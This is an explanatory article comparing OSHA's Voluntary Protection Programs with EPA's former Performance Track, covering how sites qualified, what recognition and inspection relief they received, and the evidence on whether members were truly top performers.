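# Voluntary recognition programs for good actors: OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs and EPA's Performance Track

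## What were the two programs, and why would a regulator reward good firms?

A recognition program is a voluntary government scheme that certifies firms as good performers and rewards them with praise, lighter oversight or both. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US Labor Department agency that writes and enforces workplace safety rules, started its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) in 1982 and still runs them. Despite its plural name, VPP is a single program with several levels, and nearly all its members hold the highest, Star. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes and enforces pollution rules, ran the National Environmental Performance Track from 2000 to 2009.

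Both agencies certified individual sites, not whole companies, so a manufacturer could have one plant in a program and ten outside it. In both programs, a site had to show a good record and a working management system (a written, audited routine for finding and reducing safety or environmental risks), and its managers had to promise to keep improving. In return, the agency publicly praised the site and eased its inspection burden. OSHA takes members off its routine inspection list, while EPA gave them low priority for inspection.

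### Too few inspectors, too few new rules

OSHA can visit only a small fraction of the workplaces it covers each year. In 2015, according to OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics*, the agency and its state partners had about 2,200 inspectors for more than 8 million worksites, or one for every 59,000 workers. They made about 79,000 inspections that fiscal year, and at that pace visiting every worksite once would take about a century.

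The number of inspectors has fallen since. A newer edition of OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics*, with inspection totals for fiscal 2024, puts it at about 1,850. Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* cites a 2026 count by the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, of 1,651 inspectors, 618 of them federal, for 12 million workplaces. The federation estimated that federal OSHA would need 191 years to inspect every workplace under its jurisdiction once. Unions have an interest in a larger inspectorate, but government figures also show a decline. The Labor Department's inspector general counted 736 federal inspectors in June 2025, down from 846 in February 2024, according to the magazine Safety+Health. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026), the head of OSHA, David Keeling, said he wanted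 to fill 180 vacant inspector posts.

Part of EPA's difficulty was that Congress passed the main environmental statutes in the 1970s and 1980s and then nearly stopped. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014), a study that EPA partly funded, traces the agency's interest in voluntary programs to that standstill, because officials saw a way to get environmental gains without the staff and money that rulemaking and enforcement require. Firms also had less to complain about, since a company joins only if it expects to benefit. By the mid-2000s EPA had created more than sixty voluntary programs, which took up about 2% of its workforce and some $350 million a year. OSHA also struggled to write new rules. *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, also by Coglianese and Nash, attributes this to scientific uncertainty, feuding interest groups and fear of what the courts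 would do.

### Two kinds of inspection

Inspections are either routine or triggered. The agency schedules routine inspections, which EPA officials defined as those made "when there is no specific reason to believe that a violation exists". OSHA calls them "programmed inspections". According to Coglianese and Nash, most EPA inspections were routine. A triggered inspection follows a complaint, an accident or a suspected violation.

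Both agencies offered relief from routine inspections only. According to OSHA's fact sheet *Voluntary Protection Programs*, members are exempt from programmed inspections, but employers and workers keep all their rights and duties under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. OSHA warned applicants in its information kit that complaints, accidents, chemical spills and other significant events would still bring an enforcement inspection. A member site's workers and neighbors therefore lose the unprompted visits that can reveal a hazard before anyone has complained or been hurt.

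### The reasoning, as the designers put it

VPP dates from a time when OSHA was under political threat. President Reagan took office in January 1981 promising business relief from regulation. The Department of Labor's *Thorne Auchter Administration, 1981-1984* reports that Senator Orrin Hatch told OSHA's incoming head, Thorne Auchter, that he was ready to seek the agency's abolition. Auchter, a construction executive, wanted to end the "prevailing adversary spirit" among labor, management and government. He kept the agency's roughly 1,200 inspectors while the rest of the staff shrank, and he introduced a system that exempted firms with good safety records from safety inspections and sent inspectors to firms with poor ones. The system was a stronger version of a targeting policy from the Carter years. Unions disliked it from the start, and in August 1981 the United Auto Workers listed the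 exemption among OSHA's alleged "secret plans" to dismantle enforcement.

VPP, which OSHA launched in July 1982, is based on the same sorting of firms. OSHA's founding notice, *Voluntary Protection Programs* (1982), gave the purpose as "to supplement enforcement and to provide safe and healthful working conditions" and set up three programs called Star, Praise and Try. OSHA's later fact sheet likewise presents cooperation with members as a complement to enforcement, not a replacement, and as a way to concentrate inspectors on higher-risk establishments. In 2012 testimony to Congress, carried in ISHN's *Deputy assistant secretary testifies on OSHA’s Voluntary Protection Programs*, an OSHA official also said that firms so committed to safety deserve recognition and prove that a company can be both safe and profitable.

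*Aiming for Excellence*, a 1999 EPA report that became the intellectual basis for Performance Track, illustrated the same idea with a bell curve of regulated firms' environmental performance. Leaders were at one end, firms that missed even basic standards were at the other, and the large group in the middle typically met the legal requirements and did little else. EPA would identify the leaders, reward them, and ask them to go further. Inspectors could then spend less time on leaders and more on laggards. Firms in the middle would improve because those that did not qualify could expect closer scrutiny, and because their managers would want the benefits that members received. EPA hoped to shift the whole curve toward better performance, rather than only improve a few hundred good plants.

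This way of classifying regulated parties is older than either program. Coglianese and Nash trace it to Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls under President Roosevelt. Bowles guessed that 2 or 3% of the public were inherently dishonest and about 20% would obey the law whatever others did. The remaining 75% or so wanted to be honest, provided that honesty did not make them suckers. EPA's version lacks this condition. If the middle group behaves well only while it sees cheats getting caught, rewarding the leaders will do little for it unless it also sees enforcement against the laggards.

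Daniel Fiorino, who for years directed the EPA division that ran Performance Track, gave the plainest justification for easing oversight of members. In a 2006 book, he called different regulatory treatment the program's "core premise". He argued that facilities with a strong compliance record, a sound environmental management system, community outreach and performance beyond the law "do not require the same level of regulatory oversight as others". This is a prediction about how sites behave when no one is inspecting them, and it treats a past record and documented routines as good enough evidence of present conduct to replace some inspections.

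The argument depends on several conditions. The agency must be able to tell an excellent site from one that only looks excellent on an application form. Ira Leighton, who oversaw a forerunner of Performance Track in EPA's New England office, admitted this was hard. "We know how to define bad", Leighton said, but colleagues asked to describe a good performer would give ten different answers. The chosen sites must also stay good with fewer visits, and the agency must save enough inspector hours to matter and spend them on worse sites. Firms outside the program must want the reward enough to change what they do. An agency could meet some of these conditions and not others, for example by choosing members well but freeing up few inspector hours.

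The two agencies also differed in how much they claimed for their programs. OSHA has kept to calling VPP a "supplement", although OSHA (2000), when it revised the program's criteria, credited VPP with having established that cooperation among government, industry and labor works. EPA's *Performance Track Origins and Endorsements* describes new tools to complement existing programs and encourage improvements "beyond compliance", meaning beyond what the law requires. But EPA also predicted, as Coglianese and Nash recount, that Performance Track would bring broad changes to the whole regulatory system. In its 2006 progress report, the agency presented the program as a departure from traditional regulation, meant "to change business-as-usual approaches to environmental protection". Fiorino similarly wrote that performance tracks "are designed to change the regulatory system". A program with that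 aim needs many members or a strong influence on firms that never join, whereas a supplement can justify itself by doing some good at its member sites.

### Self-selection and additionality

Two problems make it hard to tell whether such a program works, and an invented example shows both. Two furniture factories, Ash and Birch, each employ 100 people. Ash has 4 injuries a year and Birch has 8. Ash joins a recognition program and Birch does not. Three years later, Ash has 3 injuries a year and Birch has 7.

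Ash had four fewer injuries than the non-member before it joined, and it has four fewer now. The agency could still truthfully announce that the member's injury rate is less than half the non-member's. This comparison is affected by self-selection, because members choose to join and may differ from non-members before the program has any effect.

The agency could also announce, again truthfully, that injuries at Ash fell by a quarter after it joined. Yet Birch had one injury fewer too, with no program at all. Perhaps both factories bought saws with better guards. Additionality is the part of an improvement that would not have happened without the program. Nobody can observe the Ash that never joined, so an evaluator has to estimate how it would have fared, and the simplest way is to assume that it would have followed Birch. The program's effect is then Ash's change minus Birch's change:

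(3 − 4) − (7 − 8) = 0

If Ash's injuries had fallen to 2, the same calculation would give −1. One avoided injury a year would be additional, and the saws would account for the other.

Even this comparison can overstate or understate the program's effect. Ash's managers may have applied because they had just hired a good safety director and expected their numbers to improve. Ash would then have pulled ahead of Birch anyway, and the comparison would wrongly attribute the safety director's work to the program. Or Birch's managers may have seen the flag outside Ash, wanted one, and started fixing hazards in the hope of getting it. The program would then have prevented injuries at Birch, as EPA's theory predicts, but the comparison would miss that benefit.

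EPA had already run into the problem with an earlier scheme, the 33/50 program, which from 1991 asked companies to cut their releases of seventeen toxic chemicals. By 1995 releases had fallen 55% from their 1988 level, but *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash 2008) explains why the program doesn't deserve credit for all of that. About 28% of the reduction came before the program existed, and about a fifth came from one solvent that was subject to an international ban. Between 1991 and 1994 participants cut their releases by 49% and non-participants by 30%. The program may have caused some of that difference, but participants had volunteered, and self-selection would also produce a gap.

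### From 1982 to 2026

California's state safety agency set up its own version of VPP in 1979, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes, three years before OSHA announced the federal program in its notice of July 2, 1982. The federal program grew slowly for its first decade and had 542 member sites by 2000.

EPA took up the idea in January 1993, when it proposed an Environmental Leadership Program for "only the very best companies". Public comments were mixed, and the agency settled for a pilot with twelve facilities. Its New England office followed with StarTrack, which tested whether private auditors could do some of the work of government inspectors. EPA published its plan for a national program in July 1999, drawing on the pilot, StarTrack, similar schemes in a few states, and VPP. According to EPA's *Basic Information*, the agency launched Performance Track on June 26, 2000, and welcomed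 228 charter members that December.

In 2002 OSHA and EPA signed an agreement to cooperate on the two programs. Performance Track admitted 783 facilities in total and had 547 members in March 2009, when Lisa Jackson, the Obama administration's new EPA head, moved to close it. The formal notice of termination followed on May 14, 2009.

VPP outlived Performance Track and had nearly 1,900 member sites in early 2026, according to BIC Magazine's *The future of OSHA’s cooperative programs*. The column urged Congress to pass a bill, then close to a House vote, that would make VPP permanent and give it a set level of funding. Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026) reported that OSHA's rewritten manual for the program took effect on June 16, 2026. The manual requires members to adopt seven core elements of a safety management system and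 creates two new levels of recognition, Elite and Emeritus.

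## How did a site get in, and what did it receive?

OSHA admits a site to VPP only after a team of reviewers spends several days there checking its injury log and interviewing its workers. EPA admitted facilities to Performance Track based on a written application. Only OSHA set a threshold for results, requiring a site's injury rates to be below an average for its industry.

The current VPP rules are in OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), issued in May as directive CSP 03-01-005 and in force since June. The previous manual, in force from January 2020, had the same number, so older documents that cite CSP 03-01-005 refer to different rules. The new manual governs sites under federal OSHA. States with their own OSHA-approved safety agencies run their own versions of VPP, and OSHA encourages but does not require them to adopt the changes.

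The steps below apply to fixed worksites. Contractors whose crews move from job to job can also join, under separate rules that cover all their work in a defined geographic area.

### The injury-rate test

An applicant works out two rates from its own injury log. The total case incidence rate (TCIR) is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. A recordable case is one that the employer must enter in the log, which generally leaves out injuries that need only first aid. The DART rate (for "days away, restricted or transferred") counts only the cases that kept someone off work, limited their duties or moved them to another job. Neither rate includes deaths, which OSHA treats as part of the site's compliance record. The formula is:

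TCIR = (recordable cases × 200,000) / hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks.

Take an invented plant with 200 full-time workers, who together work 400,000 hours a year. It recorded 9 cases three years ago, 7 the year after and 5 last year. OSHA pools the three years:

(9 + 7 + 5) × 200,000 / 1,200,000 = 3.5

If 11 of those 21 cases led to lost days, restricted duty or a transfer, the plant's three-year DART rate is 1.8.

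The plant must count injuries to temporary workers and to any contractor's workers whom its own managers supervise. It reports injuries to other regular contractors' workers separately. If a plant gives its most dangerous jobs to a contractor that supervises its own workers, those injuries therefore stay out of the rates used to decide the plant's admission. Reviewers still look at the contractor's figures, and OSHA requires the plant to give contractors' workers equal protection. Construction sites, by contrast, must include every subcontractor's workers in their rates.

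The applicant then compares its three-year rates with its industry's averages, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes each year. Both rates must be below the averages for the same year, which can be any of the last three published years. On the worksheet, OSHA tells applicants to "select the most advantageous single year".

This choice can decide whether a plant passes. Suppose the average TCIR in the plant's industry was 2.50 in the first of the three years, 3.70 in the second and 1.40 in the third. The plant's rate of 3.5 passes because it is below the second year's average, provided its DART rate is also below that year's average. Yet 3.5 is 38% above the three-year mean of 2.53 and two and a half times the latest year's average. A plant of this size could record 21 cases in three years and still pass. The limit would be 15 if OSHA used the three-year mean and 8 if it used only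 the latest year.

An industry average that varies this much is a poor benchmark in any single year, because a plant with a steady record could fail when its industry had one unusually good year. Using the three-year mean would reduce this problem. Letting the applicant pick the year goes further, because it always favors the applicant. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Revises VPP Policies & Procedures Manual* (2008), OSHA revised the benchmark rates in December 2003 and wrote the change into its 2008 manual. By the time GAO, which investigates federal programs for Congress, published its audit *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a site had to beat the average for only one of the three years, as it does today.

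Small sites get a further allowance, because one injury can swing their rates. Suppose a workshop has 40 workers and 80,000 hours a year, in an industry whose average TCIR is 3.0 every year. OSHA first asks what the workshop's rate would be if it had two cases in a year. The answer is 5.0, which is above the industry average, so the workshop may use the best three of its last four years. If it had 0, 3, 1 and 0 cases in those years, its ordinary three-year rate is 3.3 and it fails. Without the year with three injuries, its rate is 0.8 and it passes easily. (OSHA applies the same method to the DART rate.)

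All these figures come from the employer's own log, so the test gives managers a reason to keep cases off the log. OSHA allows members to run bonus schemes that pay out when nobody reports an injury, provided the site can show what it does to keep them from discouraging reports. Reviewers examine these schemes, recalculate both rates from the log, and check whether cases listed as first aid were classified correctly.

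### A clean recent record, and the workers' consent

OSHA looks back 60 months at an applicant's dealings with the agency. Past inspections do not bar a site if it corrected the serious violations and showed good faith. Any of the following does:

- an open OSHA investigation, or a citation that the employer is still contesting
- a willful citation in the past five years
- the work-related death of an employee in the past five years, or of a contractor's employee in the past 12 months
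- a current place in OSHA's enforcement program for severe violators
- certain whistleblower cases in which the government has sided with the worker.

GAO reported in 2009 that OSHA looked back only three years for willful violations. OSHA considers the record of the company's other plants only when it traces a problem to a company-wide decision or policy.

OSHA also won't accept an application from a unionized site unless every union signs it or states in writing that it supports VPP or does not oppose it. A union can withdraw its support at any time, and the site then no longer qualifies. At sites without a union, OSHA still requires that employees support the application, and reviewers must judge this from their interviews.

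### The management system and the application

The applicant must also describe its management system. Until this year OSHA sorted the requirements into four elements: management leadership and employee involvement; worksite analysis; hazard prevention and control; and training. Since June it has used seven. Managers must lead on safety, and workers must take part. The site must find its hazards, control them, and train people to deal with them. It must also check and improve its system, and coordinate safety with contractors and staffing agencies.

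Much of this reorganizes existing requirements. Worker participation used to share a heading with management leadership, and members already had to evaluate their systems every year. VPP now uses the same list as the *Recommended Practices*, OSHA's 2016 general advice to employers, so an employer that has followed that advice for years can apply without rearranging its paperwork to fit a different list.

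Under these headings, OSHA requires managers to follow the rules they set for workers and face the same discipline for breaking them. When a worker reports a hazard, the site must track it until it is corrected. Contracts must require regular contractors to meet the site's safety requirements, and the site must be able to remove a contractor for violations. For Star, the whole system must have been working for at least a year before approval.

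The application takes about 200 hours to prepare. It includes three years of injury figures, an account of how the site meets each element, the latest annual evaluation, the top-level safety policy, an organization chart, and details of any bonus scheme and the whistleblower program. Plants that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals also answer questions about preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. Management signs a statement promising, among other things, to correct hazards promptly, protect employees who do safety work from retaliation, and explain VPP and workers' rights under it to every new hire.

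The application then joins a queue whose length depends on how many staff the regional office can spare. If the office hasn't reviewed and accepted the application within nine months, the applicant gets it back and has to ask when to resubmit an updated version. The manual has two deadlines for the on-site review that follows acceptance. OSHA's regional VPP managers are to ensure that it happens within six months, but the chapter on scheduling gives nine.

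### About four days on site

According to GAO, the first on-site review usually lasts about four days and involves three to five OSHA staff, along with volunteers who work at other VPP sites. These volunteers, called Special Government Employees, keep their regular jobs while temporarily working for the government. OSHA trains them and checks them for conflicts of interest before assigning them. Under the current rules, a team may have as few as two people, and its leader must be a federal or state employee, though a volunteer may lead a review of one of OSHA's own offices.

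Volunteers from member sites help OSHA judge applicants. OSHA gains skilled reviewers without adding staff, and a safety manager from one refinery may well notice things at another that a generalist would miss. However, the volunteers' employers have an interest in the prestige of VPP and in good relations with OSHA. For plants with highly hazardous chemicals, OSHA normally requires one of its own specialists to lead the review of chemical safety.

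The visit differs from an enforcement inspection from the start, because the team leader agrees the date with the site in advance. The team then does three things:

- It reviews documents, including the injury log, first-aid reports, accident and near-miss investigations, and records of the site's own inspections.
- It walks through the site, paying special attention to areas where injuries, complaints or the site's own surveys point to a problem.
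- It interviews managers, supervisors, record-keepers, maintenance staff and ordinary workers, including contractors' employees.

The team, not the employer, chooses whom to interview. Interviews are private, and reviewers leave names out of their notes. One of OSHA's suggested questions is "What happens if management disobeys a company safety rule?"

When reviewers find an uncontrolled hazard, they list it and brief the managers at the end of the day instead of issuing a citation. They expect the site to fix it before the review ends. If that isn't possible, the site has up to 90 days and must protect workers in the meantime. OSHA's enforcement staff can't use what the reviewers learned unless the site refuses to correct a hazard, the reviewers recommend enforcement, and the head of OSHA agrees. This makes it safer for managers to show reviewers their problems, and OSHA gets hazards fixed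 without a legal dispute.

The arrangement also makes the record less informative. Once the site has corrected the hazards, the team leader removes the notes about them from the report before sending it to OSHA's regional administrator. The report later goes into a public file. Readers can learn from it that the site met OSHA's requirements, but not how many hazards the team found.

The regional administrator then makes a recommendation to OSHA's national office, and the head of OSHA takes the final decision on every new member.

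### Star, Merit and the years after approval

A site that meets every requirement enters at the Star level. A site with a good but incomplete system, or with injury rates still too high, can enter at Merit, which lasts up to three years. OSHA gives a Merit site specific goals and expects its injury rates to meet the Star test within two years. The site must also correct the weaknesses in its system that produced the high rates. A Merit site that doesn't reach Star in time loses its membership, except in rare cases when the head of OSHA approves a second term. OSHA also runs a small Demonstration level for sites that protect workers well but don't fit the standard model, such as temporary construction projects. There it can test different rules for up to five years.

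Star membership has no end date. Every member must send OSHA a self-evaluation by February 15 each year, with its TCIR and DART rates, hours worked, the figures for its regular contractors, and progress on earlier recommendations. If a Star site's three-year rate rises until it is no longer below any of the last three industry averages, the site gets two years to bring the rate down under an OSHA-approved plan. Members must also help other employers, for example by mentoring a site that wants to join, speaking at conferences or lending staff as reviewers.

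OSHA first reviews a site for reapproval 30 to 42 months after admission, and then every three to five years. Regional administrators can extend these intervals when staff are short. A site with no deaths, no major citations and acceptable injury and illness rates since the last visit may get a compressed review, which concentrates on changes and the most hazardous operations. If part of the site's safety system no longer meets the program's requirements, the site has 90 days to fix it and then spends a year on conditional status. A later section covers what OSHA does after a death or a serious violation at a member site.

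### Elite and Emeritus

The 2026 manual adds two honors for long-standing members. One, Elite, is open to sites with 15 or more consecutive years in VPP. In each of the last five years, both of the site's injury rates must have been below that year's industry average. Over the same five years, the site must have had no work-related employee deaths, no serious citations that became final, and no failures to report a severe injury.

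This rate test is much stricter than the one for Star. In the invented industry above, a site with a steady TCIR of 3.5 would pass the Star test but fail the Elite one, because its rate was above the industry average in two of the three years.

The main benefit of Elite status is less frequent OSHA visits, every seven to eight years instead of every three to five for Star sites. In return, the site must support at least one employee as a volunteer reviewer and answer extra questions in its annual report. A site that stops meeting the criteria goes back to the Star schedule and can't regain Elite status until it has had five more clean years. OSHA plans to evaluate the new level after five years and will consider dropping it if few sites qualify or accept.

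Emeritus is for sites with 25 or more consecutive years at Star and no recent trouble. A site that accepts it leaves VPP. It files no more annual reports and gets no more reviews, but it must take down the flag, and OSHA returns it to any routine inspection list that applies. The site gets a letter from the head of OSHA and the right to buy a brass plate. OSHA's stated reasons for offering Emeritus are that some sites may no longer need regular evaluation after 25 years and that the staff time saved can go to new applicants.

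Emeritus removes inspection relief from some of the sites with the longest good records. This matters little to a site in an industry that OSHA seldom targets. A site in a high-hazard industry loses more, but it can decline Emeritus and stay at Star.

### The Safety Champions Program

Many employers cannot meet VPP's demands, and OSHA opened the Safety Champions Program for those at an earlier stage. It took effect on February 24, 2026, replacing the older OSHA Challenge, according to OSHA's *Safety Champions Program Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026). It uses the same seven elements as VPP but is meant to help employers develop a safety program, whereas VPP certifies that they already have a good one.

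Any worksite under OSHA's authority can sign up online for the Safety Champions Program. Sites in states that run their own safety agencies may also be eligible if the state has no similar program, according to OSHA's FAQ page *Safety Champions Program (SCP)*. OSHA sets no injury-rate threshold, and a site with past violations can join once any open enforcement case has closed.

Participants move through three steps, Introductory, Intermediate and Advanced. They first assess their hazards and draft a program, then put it into practice, and finally review and improve it routinely. Occupational Health & Safety (2026) describes a guide that breaks each element into actions for each step. An early goal under management leadership, for example, is for the employer to communicate its commitment to the safety program. Participants record their progress in an online tracker, and a volunteer reviewer,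 usually from a VPP site, decides from the documents whether they have completed a step, normally without visiting.

The rewards are correspondingly small. Participants get a letter of recognition after each step, and at the Advanced step they can use the program's logo and appear on OSHA's website. Participation has "no impact on any OSHA enforcement activity", so Safety Champions stay on the routine inspection list. A paper review is a weak basis for certifying a site, but this weakness matters less here than it would in VPP, because OSHA does not stop inspecting a site that passes. OSHA encourages those who finish to apply for VPP.

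### Getting into Performance Track

EPA used VPP as a model for Performance Track but made it much easier to get in, because it wanted to keep the burden of joining to a minimum. Any facility in the country could apply, whatever its size or industry, including those run by nonprofits and governments. Coglianese and Nash list four criteria for entry.

To join Performance Track, a facility needed a written **environmental management system** for meeting environmental rules and reducing its impact, usually a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. Until 2004 the facility's own staff could do the required audit of this system. From then on, EPA required an independent auditor and set out a protocol for the audit.

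EPA barred facilities from Performance Track if they had a criminal environmental conviction or guilty plea in the previous five years, or significant civil violations in the previous three.

The facility had to show two past improvements and promise progress beyond legal requirements on at least four measures. Facilities with fewer than 50 employees needed only one improvement and two commitments.

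**Community outreach.** The applicant described how it would find out about local concerns, respond to them, and keep neighbors informed of important matters.

The third criterion was central to the program, and EPA left most of its content to applicants. They chose their measures from categories that included energy use, water use, air emissions, waste, suppliers' performance, wildlife habitat, noise and vibration. A refinery could promise to improve on water, energy, waste and noise without committing to anything on air emissions. EPA encouraged applicants to address regional and national priorities by counting each commitment in those areas as two. It gave no credit for gains that would come automatically with business growth, so an electronics recycler couldn't promise to recycle more electronics.

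EPA asked for "significant" commitments but did not define how large the improvements had to be. It told each facility to choose a level that suited its own situation, capabilities and goals. None of the four criteria compared a facility's pollution with that of similar plants, whereas OSHA makes that comparison for injury rates. A heavy polluter with a clean legal record could therefore qualify by improving on its own past performance, while a plant that had already cut its pollution as far as it could might struggle to find four further improvements to promise.

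Measuring results was also complicated, and EPA issued a 25-page guide on how to "normalize" them, which broadly means adjusting them for changes in output. If a factory makes 20% more goods and produces 5% more waste, its waste per unit falls by 12.5%, so it could report progress while its total waste went up. Normalizing shows whether a plant is getting more efficient, and without it a plant could earn credit just by losing customers, but people who live nearby are exposed to the total waste.

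The application form was 29 pages long, and the instructions were more than 50. A senior manager signed the form to certify that its contents were accurate and that the facility fully complied with environmental standards. EPA officials then checked the application against the criteria without visiting the facility. After admission, members filed annual performance reports and had to renew their membership every three years.

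EPA made about 250 visits to members after admitting them. It admitted 783 facilities over the life of the program, so at least two-thirds never had such a visit. EPA learned about most members from their own reports, an auditor's opinion of their management systems, and any records from government inspectors.

OSHA's checks were more extensive than EPA's at every stage, although GAO and others have questioned how well OSHA's worked in practice. The next section examines whether either approach found the best performers.

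### What members received

The two agencies offered similar kinds of recognition, but EPA also offered some relief from regulation. The table draws on the current VPP manual and Coglianese and Nash's account of Performance Track.

| Reward | VPP | Performance Track |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Flag, plaque, and a logo for letterhead, shirts and mugs | Flag, plaque and membership certificate |
| Publicity | Press releases, stories on OSHA's website, mentions in officials' speeches | Press releases, a listing on EPA's website, articles in trade journals |
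| Access to officials | A named contact in the regional office; an OSHA official at the approval ceremony | Invitations for managers to meet high-ranking EPA officials |
| Routine inspections | Off the list for as long as membership lasts | Low priority; EPA encouraged states to follow suit |
| Hazardous waste | No relief | Longer on-site storage for large producers; fewer required self-inspections at certain facilities |
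| Routine reports to the agency | No relief, and an additional annual self-evaluation | Less frequent reports for minor sources of air pollution |
| Permits and loans | None | Flexible air permits, faster renewal of water discharge permits, better terms on some clean-water loans |

OSHA specifies the symbols of recognition in detail. A new Star site gets a 15-by-12-inch plaque with ten small blank plates for engraving the dates of later reapprovals. The site usually holds a ceremony and can invite local politicians, nearby companies and OSHA officials. The plaque and ceremony give a manager public evidence of success that head office, customers and job applicants can see.

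Inspection relief in VPP starts before admission. OSHA can take an applicant off its routine inspection list up to 75 days before the on-site review, so the site doesn't have to prepare for both at once. Members can also waive the exemption and ask to stay on the list. Performance Track's relief was weaker because a low-priority facility could still get a routine inspection. EPA could only encourage state agencies to offer the same relief, and they made their own decisions.

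The extra items in EPA's column were worth less to many members than they sound. Longer storage helped only plants that produced large amounts of hazardous waste, and less frequent air reports helped only minor sources. EPA had been more generous in an earlier program, Project XL, where it wrote special rules for individual facilities that promised superior results. Performance Track offered smaller benefits on standard terms, so EPA didn't have to negotiate with each member.

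### What the agencies never waived

Members of both programs stayed subject to the law and to triggered inspections. OSHA describes its safety standards as a minimum that it expects VPP members to exceed. VPP members, like other employers, must report a work-related death within eight hours, and a hospitalization, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours.

EPA expected Performance Track members to stay in substantial compliance with environmental law. It gave them fewer routine inspections, and its other relief concerned only paperwork, permits, storage times and loan terms.

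The law still applies under these limits, but they change how often someone checks compliance without being prompted. At a VPP site, the scheduled check is the reapproval review. OSHA announces it in advance and issues citations only if the site refuses to fix what the team finds. At a Performance Track facility, the scheduled check was mostly the annual report that the facility wrote about itself.

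## Did the programs pick the best performers?

The programs probably did not pick the best performers, although both seem to have kept out many poor ones. Officials made stronger claims. EPA's first progress report on Performance Track, in 2003, was titled *Top Performers. Solid Results*, and a later report praised the program's ability to attract "the nation's top environmental performers". In 2012 an OSHA official told a House subcommittee that VPP members were "the best of the best".

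To show that its members are the best performers, an agency needs the same measurements from sites that never applied. It could, for example, compare members' injuries per 100 workers or pounds of toxic releases with those of every other site in their industry. For Performance Track, EPA collected environmental results only from applicants. OSHA compares each applicant's injury rate with its industry's average, but a site can beat that average and still have hundreds of safer competitors.

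EPA already had some of the data it needed. Plants that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must report their releases to the public Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), whether or not they belong to the program. But Coglianese and Nash point out that EPA never used this data to screen applicants. The TRI would have covered only a minority of members anyway. About half of members held no major environmental permit, and when the program closed, 37 were post offices, for which top environmental performance is hard to define.

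According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007), Performance Track staff stressed that the program's four entry criteria were also its definition of leadership. By that definition, every member was a leader from the day EPA admitted it, and no evidence about other plants could show otherwise. Fiorino went further in his 2006 book, arguing that some facilities perform better than others and that an agency can identify the better ones from the available information. He may be right in principle, but EPA did not do the analysis.

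### Who got into Performance Track

EPA admitted 783 of 1,044 applicants, or 75%. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that a program is lax, because clear rules discourage weak candidates from applying. EPA's handling of flawed applications is more informative. A contractor, Industrial Economics, checked each form for errors and gaps. EPA staff then told the facility what was wrong, and it resubmitted, often more than once. Coglianese and Nash conclude that admitted facilities generally met the letter of the requirements, "albeit with the agency's coaching".

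Coaching helps honest applicants who struggle with a 29-page form, but it also makes the finished form less reliable evidence of conditions at the plant. In 2003 EPA visited 24 member facilities and found substandard environmental management systems at 15 of them. EPA's paper reviews had rarely found such faults, which became less common after the agency required an independent assessment.

Compliance problems were the most common reason EPA recorded for not admitting applicants to Performance Track. EPA gave this reason for 31% of the applicants it did not admit, and faulty management systems for only 6%. Its database had no recorded reason for 35%.

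### Admitted applicants against rejected ones

Fei Yu and Cary Coglianese tested whether this screening had separated cleaner plants from dirtier ones. They looked up annual toxic releases from 1988 to 2002 for facilities that applied between June 2000 and February 2004. Only about 200 facilities had Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) data, but counting each year at each facility separately gave as many as 3,022 observations.

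They then ran regressions, which estimate how much one thing differs with another while holding other recorded factors constant. In simplified form, the equation is:

releases = a + b × admitted + c × other factors + error

Here "admitted" is 1 for a facility that EPA let in and 0 for one that it rejected or that withdrew. The other factors included industry, region, number of employees, the size of the parent company, and the poverty and education levels of the surrounding area. The coefficient b is the difference in pounds of toxic releases between admitted facilities and other applicants. Yu and Coglianese estimated b with three different sets of factors and got about −850,000 with one set and about −3 million with the other two. All three estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level.

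So EPA chose the cleaner applicants, at least by weight of chemicals released, though it did not look at their releases. Perhaps plants with heavy releases also tended to have the compliance problems that EPA screened for.

The result can't show that members were leaders, because the regressions include only plants that applied. Suppose rejected applicants released 4 million pounds a year on average, admitted applicants 1 million, and similar plants that never applied half a million. Then b would be −3 million, as in two of the real regressions, but members would still release twice as much as the plants that never applied.

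The evidence for the gap is also closer in size to 200 plants than to 3,022 separate observations, because a plant's releases in one year resemble its releases the year before. When Yu and Coglianese adjusted releases for the risk they posed to people, or looked at water discharges, they found no significant difference between admitted and rejected applicants. The Regulatory Review's *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, a short summary of the research by Coglianese and Nash, omits these results and describes the admitted facilities simply as having stronger environmental performance.

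### Members against their own industries

EPA's inspector general came closest to making the missing comparison. In 2006, evaluators drew a random sample of 40 Performance Track members and compared each one's record with its sector average where data were available. Of the 27 facilities with toxic release data, 22 released less than their sector average and 5 released more. Of the 35 with usable compliance records, 22 did better than average and 13 had more compliance problems.

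Brian Mannix, the official responsible for the program, replied that the EPA Office of Inspector General's findings confirmed what the agency already knew, that "Performance Track members lead their peers in environmental performance". EPA also said that the draft report had the wrong compliance information for one facility and that another had misreported its own toxic releases. The Office of Inspector General made some corrections but kept its conclusion that most members were better than average and that the presence of the others reduced "the integrity and value of the brand".

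Samples this small leave a lot of room for error. If the sample was representative, the share of all members with above-average toxic releases could plausibly have been anywhere from 8% to 37%, and the share with above-average compliance problems anywhere from 23% to 54%. (These are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.)

Beating the average is also easier than it sounds, because a few very large polluters can raise a sector's average far above what its typical plant releases. If nine plants each release 10,000 pounds a year and a tenth plant releases a million, the average is 109,000 pounds and nine of the ten beat it. The evaluators did not report how many non-members beat the average, or by how much the members beat it, so 22 out of 27 could be an impressive result or an ordinary one.

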